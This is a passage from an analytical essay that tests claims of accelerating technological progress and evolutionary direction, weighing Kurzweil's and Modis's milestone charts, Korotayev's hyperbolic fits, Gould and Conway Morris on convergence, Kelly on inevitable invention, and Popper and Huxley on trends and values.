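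The difference matters for Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On the chart, the rate doubles whenever half the time left before the curve becomes infinite has passed. The first doubling after life began took about two billion years, and the one starting in 1900 took fifty. A steady ten-year doubling can't extend far into the past. If milestones came every 45 years in 1950, then thirty doublings earlier, in 1650, they would have come every 48 billion years. Kurzweil does hold that doubling used to take longer, but even his double exponential stays finite at every date, unlike the chart's curve.

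### How memory could produce the same line

A list of milestones depends on what happened and on what people remember. Suppose that one equally important event happens every year, so history does not accelerate, but people are a tenth as likely to list an event from 1,000 years ago as one from 100 years ago. There were ten times as many events between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 10 and 100 years ago, but each is about a tenth as likely to make the list, so the list contains about the same number from both periods.

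Events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline always produce the straight line in Kurzweil's chart. Modis's list is spaced this way, with about three milestones for every tenfold stretch of time. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) proves the general result. Let x be an event's time before the present. If log(x) falls by the same amount from each event to the next, then x shrinks by the same factor each time, and the wait until the next event is a fixed fraction of x. The post adds that someone in 1600 would have listed as many great events from the previous century as we would from the twentieth. A list maker today might reduce all those earlier events to "the Reformation".

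Modis's labels show the same compression. His Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method, which together span nearly two centuries, while the transistor and the Internet, less than fifty years apart, belong to separate milestones. His time intervals also widen further back in time, merging ancient events that happened tens of thousands of years apart.

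Combining fifteen lists averages out the quirks of individual authors, such as a geologist's interest in rocks, but it does not solve this problem because all the authors looked back from roughly the same date. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates how people remember less of the more distant past with a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backward. Most people manage the last few centuries easily but struggle before about 1400.

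The chapter also objects that the biological milestones mostly lead toward humans. One of them is the first orangutan, a minor event for life in general. A list of steps toward the honeybee would include the first insects, the first wings and the first bees, which all appeared more than 100 million years ago. There is no particular reason to expect the milestones on such a list to cluster near the present.

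The beginning of the chart has a similar problem. Helium nuclei formed within minutes of the Big Bang, and the first atoms formed about 380,000 years later. On Kurzweil's axes, these events from nearly 14 billion years ago would fall far below the line because the waits between them were so short. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, accordingly separates a slowing phase in the universe's first few billion years from the later growth of complexity. A single accelerating process from physics to computers is therefore hard to find even in the work of Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the idea of a law.

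Selective memory is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Kurzweil's best reply is that nobody thinks the Internet took a million years to develop, and that a billion years ago, little happened in any given million years. Evidence that doesn't depend on lists of milestones, such as the size of the human population, also shows that human history sped up. But the chart itself is weak evidence of acceleration, because selective memory would produce the same line as real acceleration.

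### The dispute over extending the line

In September 2005 the political blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, complained in the Washington Monthly that the chart was misleading because it stopped about thirty years before the present. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that, at 46, he cared whether the Singularity was forty years away or imminent.

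Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past.

Kelly revived the argument in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. He reproduced Drum's chart and argued that it would have looked much the same at almost any time in history. In his example, Benjamin Franklin draws the chart in 1800 and finds a singularity in 1800. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who draws the chart. Kelly concluded that any chart with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at time zero, which is always the present.

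In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (May 2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He would extend a straight line only if the time axis was linear and the other axis logarithmic, and only after checking that the technologies involved had room to keep improving. He pointed to another chart in his book, which does have a linear time axis and shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the cell phone. He also compared the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, a boundary that is hard to see past.

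Kurzweil is right that the line does not extend into the future. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the line never reaches the present, let alone 2045. But the same pattern can be plotted on other axes. Plotted against calendar years, the equation above rises to infinity at the chart's zero date. Drum's extension is therefore a fair test of the chart as a law with that zero date. The law fails, because inventions on the scale of the transistor were not arriving weekly in 2005.

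Kelly is right that the person drawing the chart chooses the zero date, but he overstates the point about logarithmic axes. Halley's comet returns about every 76 years, so its returns would form a flat line on the same chart, with no singularity. Whether Franklin would have seen a singularity depends on which milestones he chose. With Modis's milestones and a zero date of 1800, the last three intervals between milestones before the industrial revolution take up 45, 73 and 93 percent of the remaining time, so the line bends and the acceleration appears to fade. If Franklin had made his own list and filled it with recent events, such as Newton's physics and the American Revolution, he might well have found a straight line that ended in his own day. Kelly's argument works only if people favor milestones from their own time.

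If the chart shows only past acceleration, as Kurzweil's reply implies, it does not support 2045 or any other date, despite its title. The chart of adoption times cannot replace it, because that chart covers little more than a century of communications technology and leaves out biology.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis read the data he had supplied to Kurzweil as a sign that change was about to slow down, the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005) he accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of data and estimates of uncertainty.

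He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, so one followed by a wait of 50 years brings twice as much change as one followed by a wait of 100.

Modis plotted these amounts against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date, and fitted two curves. One was an exponential, which on this scale is equivalent to the hyperbola in calendar time, because each wait is a fixed fraction of the one before. The other was the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of an S-curve. Both fitted well, and the bell curve fitted slightly better, but Modis considered this a weak argument and put more weight on the curves' predictions.

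| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

If the exponential trend had held, milestones would have come every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), an update of his original paper, Modis reported that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He still expected the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and saw no need for a Singularity.

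Five years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He expected the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) kept a date around 2050 and suggested that this milestone might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

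By Modis's count, the next milestone came 28 years after the Internet. The S-curve had predicted 38 years and the exponential 14, so neither was especially accurate. The new analysis covers 14 human milestones, starting with the control of fire, and in its list of major events no wait is longer than the one before it. The peak and decline that Modis describes therefore appear only in his extrapolation.

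A hyperbola with a later zero date fits the AI milestone better than either of his forecasts. If T is 2045 and each wait takes half the remaining time, the milestone after 1995 was due in 2020, close to Modis's date for AI, and the one after 2023 would be due around 2034. The failure of the exponential forecasts therefore rules out an early zero date but not the hyperbola itself, though other dates near 2045 would fit about as well. The two readings now differ by about sixteen years on the next milestone, which would make a good test if people could agree on what a milestone is.

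### Who decides what counts

In effect, Modis decides which events count as milestones. In his 2012 chapter, he recounts that a woman advised him to include Facebook because she thought it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. In 2025 he labeled his newest milestone "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media".

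Modis sought other people's input for the 2025 analysis by writing to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two of them, along with a physicist and an engineer, suggested one or two additions each, and he took this as tacit approval of the rest. Most of the 128 events, the latest of which is AI, came from Sagan, from Boyer, from Modis and a colleague, and from ChatGPT, which supplied 25 that Modis then checked and edited.

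Small changes to such a list can reverse its trend. In Modis's original list, modern physics comes 123 years after the industrial revolution. *Machines of Loving Grace* criticizes Kurzweil's milestones for leaving out the railroad, the telegraph, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table. Adding those four would cut the average gap between milestones in that period to about 25 years, half as long as the gaps in the twentieth century, and the acceleration would seem to have peaked before 1900. Kurzweil could restore it by adding antibiotics, spaceflight and the personal computer, since neither he nor Modis has a rule for when to stop adding milestones.

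Modis's formula derives the change a milestone brings from the wait for the next milestone, so it cannot give a value for AI's contribution until the next milestone arrives. Counting smartphones as a milestone in 2007 would shorten the wait after the Internet and more than double the Internet's calculated contribution, though nothing about the Internet would have changed.

Modis also considered whether the acceleration might be an illusion of memory, and says he kept this passage in his 2012 chapter over the editor's vehement objections. By 2025 he thought the danger small. He argued that the most important milestones should be remembered, and that the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onward, mostly determine his curve. Nobody is likely to have forgotten something as important as the printing press in so short a period. But the bias can arise without forgetting if a list maker groups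 older events more coarsely than recent ones, as Modis did with the Renaissance.

### Korotayev, Panov and a date near 2027

Korotayev has the best argument that the pattern reflects more than one man's choices. In 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, which he had compiled without knowing of Modis's work. Panov and Modis used no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

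Korotayev replaced the wait with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and let a computer find the zero date that fit best. The results were

Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Under these formulas, the next milestone arrives after 49 percent of the remaining time on Modis's list and 53 percent on Panov's. In his full fits, Korotayev also let the power of the remaining time vary and got 1.003 and 1.01, almost exactly the 1 of a simple hyperbola. He had at first seriously doubted both lists, but the match persuaded him that a simple law had governed the growth of complexity on Earth for four billion years.

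The fits look more impressive than they are. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies on the curve, was 0.999 for both lists. But the waits on Modis's list span eight powers of ten, so a moderate error on each point hardly lowers R². With the zero date at 2000, a typical wait on that list differs from the straight-line fit by about a quarter, yet R² is still above 0.998. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* plotted Modis's data on ordinary axes, where the few oldest events dominate, and got an R² of only 0.7.

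The independence of the lists is also weaker evidence than Korotayev thinks. It rules out copying, but Modis and Panov worked at almost the same time. If people remember events in proportion to how recent they are, two people working separately in 2002 should produce nearly the same curve, with nearly the same zero date, even from entirely different books. Lists from other centuries would be a better test. Korotayev mentions one early case, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used human history to calculate a turning point. One version of the calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, as the memory explanation would predict. Another gave 2025, which fits Korotayev's view better.

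The zero date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation, from essentially the same list, gave 2004. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a different series and method and got 1981. An uncertainty of twenty years or more makes little difference to events a million years ago, but it covers most of the period in which people expect a Singularity.

Korotayev interprets the date, 2027 or 2029, as an inflection point after which change gradually slows, rather than as an explosion. He thinks the slowing began some decades ago. The formulas contain no slowdown. At the start of 2026 they implied a new milestone every eighteen months on Modis's list and every six months on Panov's. Someone who counted each large advance in AI separately could claim that milestones were arriving that fast, but Modis counts AI as one milestone. Korotayev bases his case for a slowdown mainly on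 a different curve, which a list maker's memory could not have influenced.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in Science titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". As Korotayev recounts, they found that the world's population from the year 1 to 1958 closely followed a hyperbola that became infinite on that date. Korotayev's rounded version of their formula is 215 billion divided by (2027 − t), where t is the year. The table compares the formula's results with historical and United Nations population estimates.

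| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 31 | 7.9 |

By 13 November 2026 the world's population had reached only about 8.3 billion. Korotayev says that von Foerster's group never expected an infinite population, and meant that a centuries-old pattern would soon have to end. The pattern began to end in the early 1970s, about fifty years before the date of the singularity, as birth rates fell in one country after another.

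Until then, larger populations grew by a larger percentage each year. The usual explanation is that more people produce more inventions, which allow the Earth to support more people. This feedback resembles Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. It stopped without any shortage of matter or energy, because people who could raise more children chose to have fewer. Kurzweil could reply, correctly, that computers do not make such choices, but the companies that build them choose how much to spend. The example also shows that a hyperbola can fit centuries of data well and then fail within a generation.

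Population growth may also explain why the milestones accelerate. The blog post *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) compared Modis's data with population over the past two thousand years and found that both rose at about the same rate. It argued that more people have more ideas, so the acceleration can be explained without complexity that feeds on itself. Korotayev cites similar calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by nearly the same factor.

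This explanation doesn't apply to the billions of years before humans, but for human history it is simpler than a cosmic law. It also predicts that milestones will stop accelerating as population growth slows. Its numbers are rough. Dividing Korotayev's formula for Modis's list by his formula for population gives about one milestone per century per billion people, half the figure in the post's title. At that lower rate, eight billion people should produce a milestone about every twelve years. Modis has counted one since 1995, so either his list omits some or a larger population no longer produces more of them.

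## Whether evolution and technology have a direction

A process can speed up without heading anywhere, so the direction of evolution needs evidence of its own. Arguments about it often run together three claims:

- Complexity has risen over the history of life.
- Something drives it to rise, as natural selection would if it generally favored complex creatures over simple ones.
- The outcome was bound to occur, so a second Earth would also have produced something like brains and computers.

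Saying that evolution and technology have a direction can mean that complexity rises, that something drives the rise, or that particular outcomes are certain. The first claim does not imply the second, nor the second the third. Kurzweil's argument depends on the first two, because his law says that each stage supplies better tools for the next and his forecasts assume that this will continue. Those forecasts could hold even if human beings were a fluke. Kelly's argument depends on all three, because he thinks technology extends tendencies already present in life and that its main inventions would appear in roughly the same order if history ran again.

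### How complexity can rise without a drive

Few biologists doubt that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this rise does not require a drive toward complexity. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he explains that life began close to a "left wall", the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so lineages that wander at random from there have room to move only toward greater complexity. Elsewhere he compared this to a drunkard who staggers along a sidewalk with the wall of a bar on one side and drifts away from the wall without trying to.

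For example, suppose 64 lineages start at level 0, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 0, where the other half stay.

| Steps | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | – | – | – | – | 0.75 |
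| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | – | – | 1.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The maximum and average complexity both rise, although a lineage that has left the wall of minimum complexity is no more likely to move up than down. The minimum is still the most common level. Gould says the same of life, in which bacteria have always been the most common form. People miss this when they look only at the most complex creature of each period, from trilobite to fish to dinosaur to human.

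If something drives complexity upward, lineages that start well above the minimum possible complexity should become more complex more often than they become simpler. Daniel McShea, a paleobiologist, looked for this pattern in the backbones of mammals, and George Boyajian looked for it in the folded seams of ammonite shells. Gould reports that neither found any tendency toward greater complexity.

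Later work has been more favorable to the idea of a drive toward complexity. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) examined more than 1,100 living species and found strong evidence that their backbones had tended to become more complex. But a trend in mammal backbones could have causes that don't apply to life as a whole. According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026), biologists commonly accept that maximum complexity has increased but still disagree about the mechanism.

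McShea later proposed, with the philosopher Robert Brandon, that complexity tends to increase even without natural selection, because parts that start out alike accumulate different accidental changes. The pickets of a new fence are identical, but after twenty years one has rotted, another has split and a third has lost its paint. The fence has become more complex by a measure that counts differences among parts, but it is also a worse fence. Such a tendency would support Kelly, who lists complexity among technology's tendencies, but it gives little support to Kurzweil, for whom order must fit a purpose.

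Gould's wall also has a weakness. *Beyond the Second Law* (2025) objects that a single line from simple to complex misrepresents the many ways of being complex. A tapeworm, for example, has a simpler body than its ancestors because it has no gut, but it may need two or three host species to complete its life cycle.

### What biologists objected to in Kelly

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne reviewed *What Technology Wants* for The New York Times in November 2010. In an extract reproduced by Macaulay ePortfolios' *Book Review* (2010), he says that no law or force pushes evolution in a single direction. He calls the rise in average complexity "a default trend" from a simple start, and notes that some species, including fleas, became simpler. His blog post *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010) recounts that when the journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly in public that most orthodox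 biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly replied, "Well, they're wrong!" Coyne praises the book's history of technology there but concludes that if evolution has no direction, Kelly's claim that life and technology obey the same laws fails.

Coyne is right that Kelly treats a minority position as if it were well established. But Coyne overstates his case when he says that scientists completely reject it, because some biologists defend driven trends or predictable outcomes. These biologists do not invoke the external forces that Coyne attributes to Kelly.

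Kurzweil is open to the same criticism when he presents brains and then computers as successive stages of evolution. The astronomer Robert Jastrow had told an earlier version of that story, in which an "inexorable trend toward greater intelligence" led to minds in silicon. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied that life is a bush with millions of branches, not a ladder, and that most many-celled animals are insects, which have thrived without getting smarter.

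Technology may still have a direction. Engineers try to make things better, buyers pay them for it, and written records let each generation start where the last one stopped. Gould himself accepted that culture can progress in ways that natural selection does not. But if technology's direction comes from human purposes, it began with people, or at the earliest with other animals that make tools, and was not inherited from biological evolution. That would be a serious problem for Kelly and a smaller one for Kurzweil, who can still argue that people use tools to make better tools.

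### Replaying the history of life

In a thought experiment about inevitability, Gould rewound the tape of life to the distant past and let it run again. He expected a radically different result each time. His 1994 article lists four events without which people would not exist. A small, rare lineage of early animals with a stiffening rod along the back survived the Cambrian period. Some fish evolved fin bones that could bear weight on land. An asteroid or comet killed off the dinosaurs. A lineage of African primates began to walk upright.

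Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge paleontologist, bases the opposite conclusion on convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar adaptations. In *Evolution* (2010), he notes that frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved forms suited to burrowing, climbing and living in torrents. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America. He counts at least two and perhaps four origins of flight among the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. He argues that if one lineage had died out, another would probably have produced something similar.

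The strength of this argument depends on how closely the outcomes have to match. Flying animals have evolved many times, but the economist Jason Collins notes in *Kelly's What Technology Wants* that feathers and the human brain have each appeared only once. Frogs that evolved similar traits separately also started with the same bones and much the same genes, so they show what evolution tends to do with a frog, but not whether a rerun from the first cells would produce any frogs. Human intelligence is especially weak evidence for inevitability, because anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was.

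### Lenski's bacteria

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria in a lab, though they can't rerun the history of life on Earth. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from nearly identical *E. coli* cells. Each day his team moved 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little sugar, where the cells multiplied a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The team froze samples every 500 generations and can revive them to restart evolution from those points.

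The liquid in the flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For 15 years, no population evolved the ability to do so. Then, after more than 30,000 generations, one did, and its numbers rose sharply. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations with this ability.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations for how the population evolved the ability to use citrate. The first was a single extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time. Samples of every age should then have about the same chance of evolving the ability again. The second was a mutation that worked only in cells that had already changed in some other way, so only later samples would succeed. The researchers restarted the population thousands of times from samples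 of different ages. More than a dozen restarts evolved citrate use, all from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. So the population's history mattered, as Gould would have predicted, and the innovation was rare even with the right history.

Conway Morris accepts the result but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability by taking in a small loop of DNA from another cell. Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde, who dispute Lenski's interpretation, also object that their group obtained citrate users within weeks by growing *E. coli* under conditions that rewarded the ability more directly. But they acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no more citrate users had appeared in Lenski's flasks after another 20 years.

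The experiment therefore partly supports both sides. All twelve populations evolved to grow faster on the sugar, so the general improvement was repeatable. The one large innovation depended on accidents of history under one set of conditions but appeared quickly under another. An outcome can be almost certain for bacteria in general but very unlikely for the population in a particular flask.

### Kelly's three forces

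Kelly's theory has room for accidents. In *What Technology Wants*, he argues that three forces shape the evolution of life: structure (the limits and patterns set by physics and chemistry), historical accident, and adaptation through natural selection. In technology, human choice takes the place of natural selection.

Electric power illustrates the difference. Once people understand magnets and wires, physics makes generators and motors an obvious next step. The voltage of household sockets, 120 volts in the United States and 230 in most of Europe, is largely an accident of history. Whether a country generates its electricity from coal or uranium is mostly a choice.

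Kelly argues that structure makes technology's general path inevitable. In *Convergence*, a chapter of the same book, he applies this only to the archetype of an invention, such as the electric light bulb, and not to its "species", such as a bulb with a particular filament and shape. The distinction is sensible, but it makes his claim easier to defend the more vaguely he describes the invention. "A way of making light from electricity" was far more likely to appear than Edison's bulb, and "a better lamp" was more likely still.

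### Simultaneous invention

If inventions are bound to occur, several people should often make the same one independently. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) collects many examples, including 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, though accounts disagree about who was first. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret derived the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction.

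Lists of examples cannot show how common multiple invention is, because they leave out inventions that only one person made. Brian Potter tried to correct for that in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by looking for rival efforts that seemed independent for about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

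Independent discovery is much less common for ordinary discoveries. In a survey published in 1974, more than six in ten scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and Kelly counts such impressions as his strongest evidence. But scientists work on many projects in a career. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, uses another question from the same survey to estimate the risk of being beaten at about 2.5 percent per project. Studies of recent papers gave similar figures. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for ideas that people already recognize as important, it falls to 12 percent.

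Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who analyzed 1,546 cases of multiple discovery. The numbers of discoveries made by two people, three people and so on followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly infers that individual discoverers are interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also implies that nobody makes some of the possible discoveries, at least until a later generation tries. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, 37 percent have exactly one, 18 percent have two, 6 percent have three, and 37 percent have none.

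Hindsight explains part of Kelly's evidence. Potter's list contains only things that people invented, so it cannot include important inventions that they could have made but did not.

Contact between researchers explains another part of the agreement. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and the wartime physicists had read the same journals until shortly before the secrecy began. Their agreement shows that people with that education could reach the idea, which is not enough to support Kelly's argument. When contact breaks down for longer, research can diverge. Clancy describes a study which found that the topics of papers from the two sides in the First World War grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a type of problem that Soviet mathematicians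 had worked on extensively.

### The order of inventions on separate continents

The best test of Kelly's view would compare societies that had no contact at all. Kelly approximates this test with the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared separately in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations arose and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. He and a research librarian, Michelle McGinnis, also compiled 83 later inventions found on more than one continent and again saw a similar order.

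These correlations are less remarkable than they look, because prehistory is so long. Suppose nine inventions fall into three eras, three to an era, and their order within each era is random on each of two continents. The expected correlation between the continents is still 0.9. A high correlation may therefore show no more than that stone flakes came long before sewing, and sewing long before farming.

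Even that broad order follows largely from what each invention requires. Kelly agrees that people cannot weave cloth before they can make thread, so he looks for sequences without such a reason. He says that metalwork always follows pottery, even though it does not have to. But people in what is now southeastern Turkey hammered copper into beads before they made pottery, and people around the Great Lakes of North America also worked copper first. If "metalwork" means smelting ore, Kelly's order holds up better, but then the cause is obvious, because people learned to control high temperatures by firing pottery in kilns.

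The continents were not fully separate either. The first Americans brought knowledge from Asia, and Kelly acknowledges that some of the 83 later inventions may have spread through travel. The blowgun is a better example of independent invention. Hunters in South America and Southeast Asia used similar tubes, padded darts and poisons, and even held the weapon in the same unusual way. Both groups lived in dense forest with prey overhead, so similar problems and materials may be enough to explain the resemblance.

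Coyne raised the wheel as a counterexample. In a passage quoted by The Week, he says it never appeared in the New World or Australia until Europeans brought it. This is slightly wrong, since archaeologists have found wheeled toys in Mexico. Kelly mentions the toys himself and notes that Mexico had no carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones. The toys suggest that the idea was easy to think of, but the lack of carts, which Mexico had no oxen or horses to pull, shows that an idea can exist for centuries without becoming a technology.

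Kelly can answer that an invention becomes inevitable only when conditions are right, and that they were not right for the cart without draft animals. That answer is reasonable for the cart. But if the only evidence that conditions were right is that the invention appeared, no missing invention could count against his claim, so he would need to list the conditions in advance.

### Whether Moore's law was inevitable

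Kelly's and Kurzweil's views are closest on computing. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), Kelly considers the theory that Moore's Law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, which Moore more or less accepted. Kelly replies that several such trends began before anyone noticed them. Magnetic storage density, for example, was already growing exponentially from 1956. He also argues that belief alone is not enough, because investors would have liked solar panels and batteries to improve as quickly as chips, but these had not.

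Kelly's best argument is physical. A smaller transistor is faster, cheaper and uses less power, so one kind of progress brings the others. Larger aircraft and taller buildings need more energy and material, and he finds no comparable exponential trends in them. Miniaturization is a real cause of the trend in computing, and it also explains why that trend has limits. From about 2005, shrinking transistors no longer reduced power use as it had before, and processors' clock speeds stopped climbing.

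Kelly concludes that the course of Moore's law is fixed but that its slope, the rate of improvement, can change. IBM, for example, improved the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year for decades, then set a target of 60 percent when competitors threatened it. Kelly imagines that if communism had won the Cold War, Soviet engineers would still have discovered Moore's law, only more slowly. Soviet history can't be used to test this, because the Soviet computer industry relied heavily on copying Western designs.

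If money and policy can change the slope, though, they might also bring it close to zero. Kelly's opening example shows how. In 1953 the United States Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft and found that the curve would reach orbital speed within four years. Sputnik reached orbit on schedule, and astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but people have traveled hardly any faster since. By contrast, the price of solar panels per watt fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, helped by subsidies and mass production, so they are no longer an example, as Kelly had used them, of a technology that belief and money could not speed up.

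Kelly expects any one curve to flatten, but he thinks people will then start to measure something else, so "Moore's Law — redefined — will never end." The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, says the law has ended after fifty years. The two may agree on the facts about chips, because Brooks means a particular trend, while Kelly means whatever measure of computing is still improving, and there will probably always be one.

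### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that it is a mistake to treat a trend as a law. A law describes what happens whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, while a trend describes what happened in one place over one period. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, and one cannot identify those conditions from the trend alone. Popper's example was population growth, which he said could persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and then began a long decline.

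By this standard, Kurzweil's "law" of accelerating returns is a trend rather than a law. We know of only one history of life and technology, so nobody can check whether the same acceleration happens elsewhere. Kurzweil compares his law to the gas laws, because a gas behaves predictably even though each of its molecules moves unpredictably. But physicists have tested the gas laws on many samples, and they know the conditions under which those laws fail.

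Christian Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies Popper's criticism of historicism to Kurzweil and other futurists, and concludes that their predictions "aren't scientific by any means". That is too harsh, because Popper did not object to forecasts that state their conditions, and Kurzweil's equations for computing come close to doing so. They rest on stated assumptions about spending and research effort, and the assumption about research effort failed when economists tested it on chips. Kurzweil also claims more broadly that all evolutionary processes accelerate, but he gives no conditions under which the acceleration would stop.

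## From continuity to optimism

Suppose that technology does continue evolution, in whichever sense the evidence allows. Kurzweil and Kelly still have to get from there to the conclusion that people should welcome it. Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. Technology continues the process that produced life and minds.
2. That process tends to produce more of something, which is order for Kurzweil and options for Kelly.
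3. More of that thing is good.
4. The gains outweigh whatever the process destroys.

Premises 3 and 4 are judgments about value, and evolutionary theory does not supply them.

### Huxley's objection

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, made this point in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 lecture at Oxford. Some of his contemporaries argued that because moral feelings had evolved, evolution could tell people how to behave. Huxley replied that immoral feelings had evolved too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing that both kinds of feeling evolved therefore gives no new reason to prefer one to the other.

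He blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". The fittest organisms are the ones that suit the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, microscopic algae and the organisms that turn snow red.

Huxley concluded that societies make moral progress by fighting the evolutionary process instead of copying it. He was enthusiastic about science for the same reason, and saw no limit to how far intelligence and will could improve the conditions of life. On his view, a vaccine is good partly because it interrupts natural selection. He therefore shared some of Kurzweil's hopes, but based them on opposing evolution rather than continuing it.

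Huxley probably separated nature and ethics too sharply. Sympathy and cooperation evolved too, and he himself noted that wolves can hunt in packs only because they refrain from attacking one another. But evolution also produced parasites and infanticide, so we still need some other standard to judge which of its products are good.

Besides appealing to evolution, Kurzweil and Kelly both argue that technology has made people's lives better. Their evidence for this would be just as good if technology had nothing to do with evolution. A mother whose child recovers from pneumonia has reason to be glad of antibiotics whether or not they are a continuation of evolution.

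### Kurzweil's record of progress

Kurzweil's case for optimism begins with the falling cost of computing. David Honigmann, who reviewed *The Singularity Is Nearer* for The Spectator, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review, a 4,000-fold increase. Kurzweil expects other goods to become cheaper too. According to Nautilus (2024), he predicts that vertical farming will make food far cheaper by the late 2020s and that 3-D printing will end housing shortages. He also expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2030, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year.

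He supports these hopes with figures on human welfare. A review published by the Cato Institute cites two: the share of people in extreme poverty fell by 50 percent between 1998 and 2018, and 87 percent of the world can now read. In the reviewer's summary, the law of accelerating returns is directly responsible for improvements in nearly every aspect of life.

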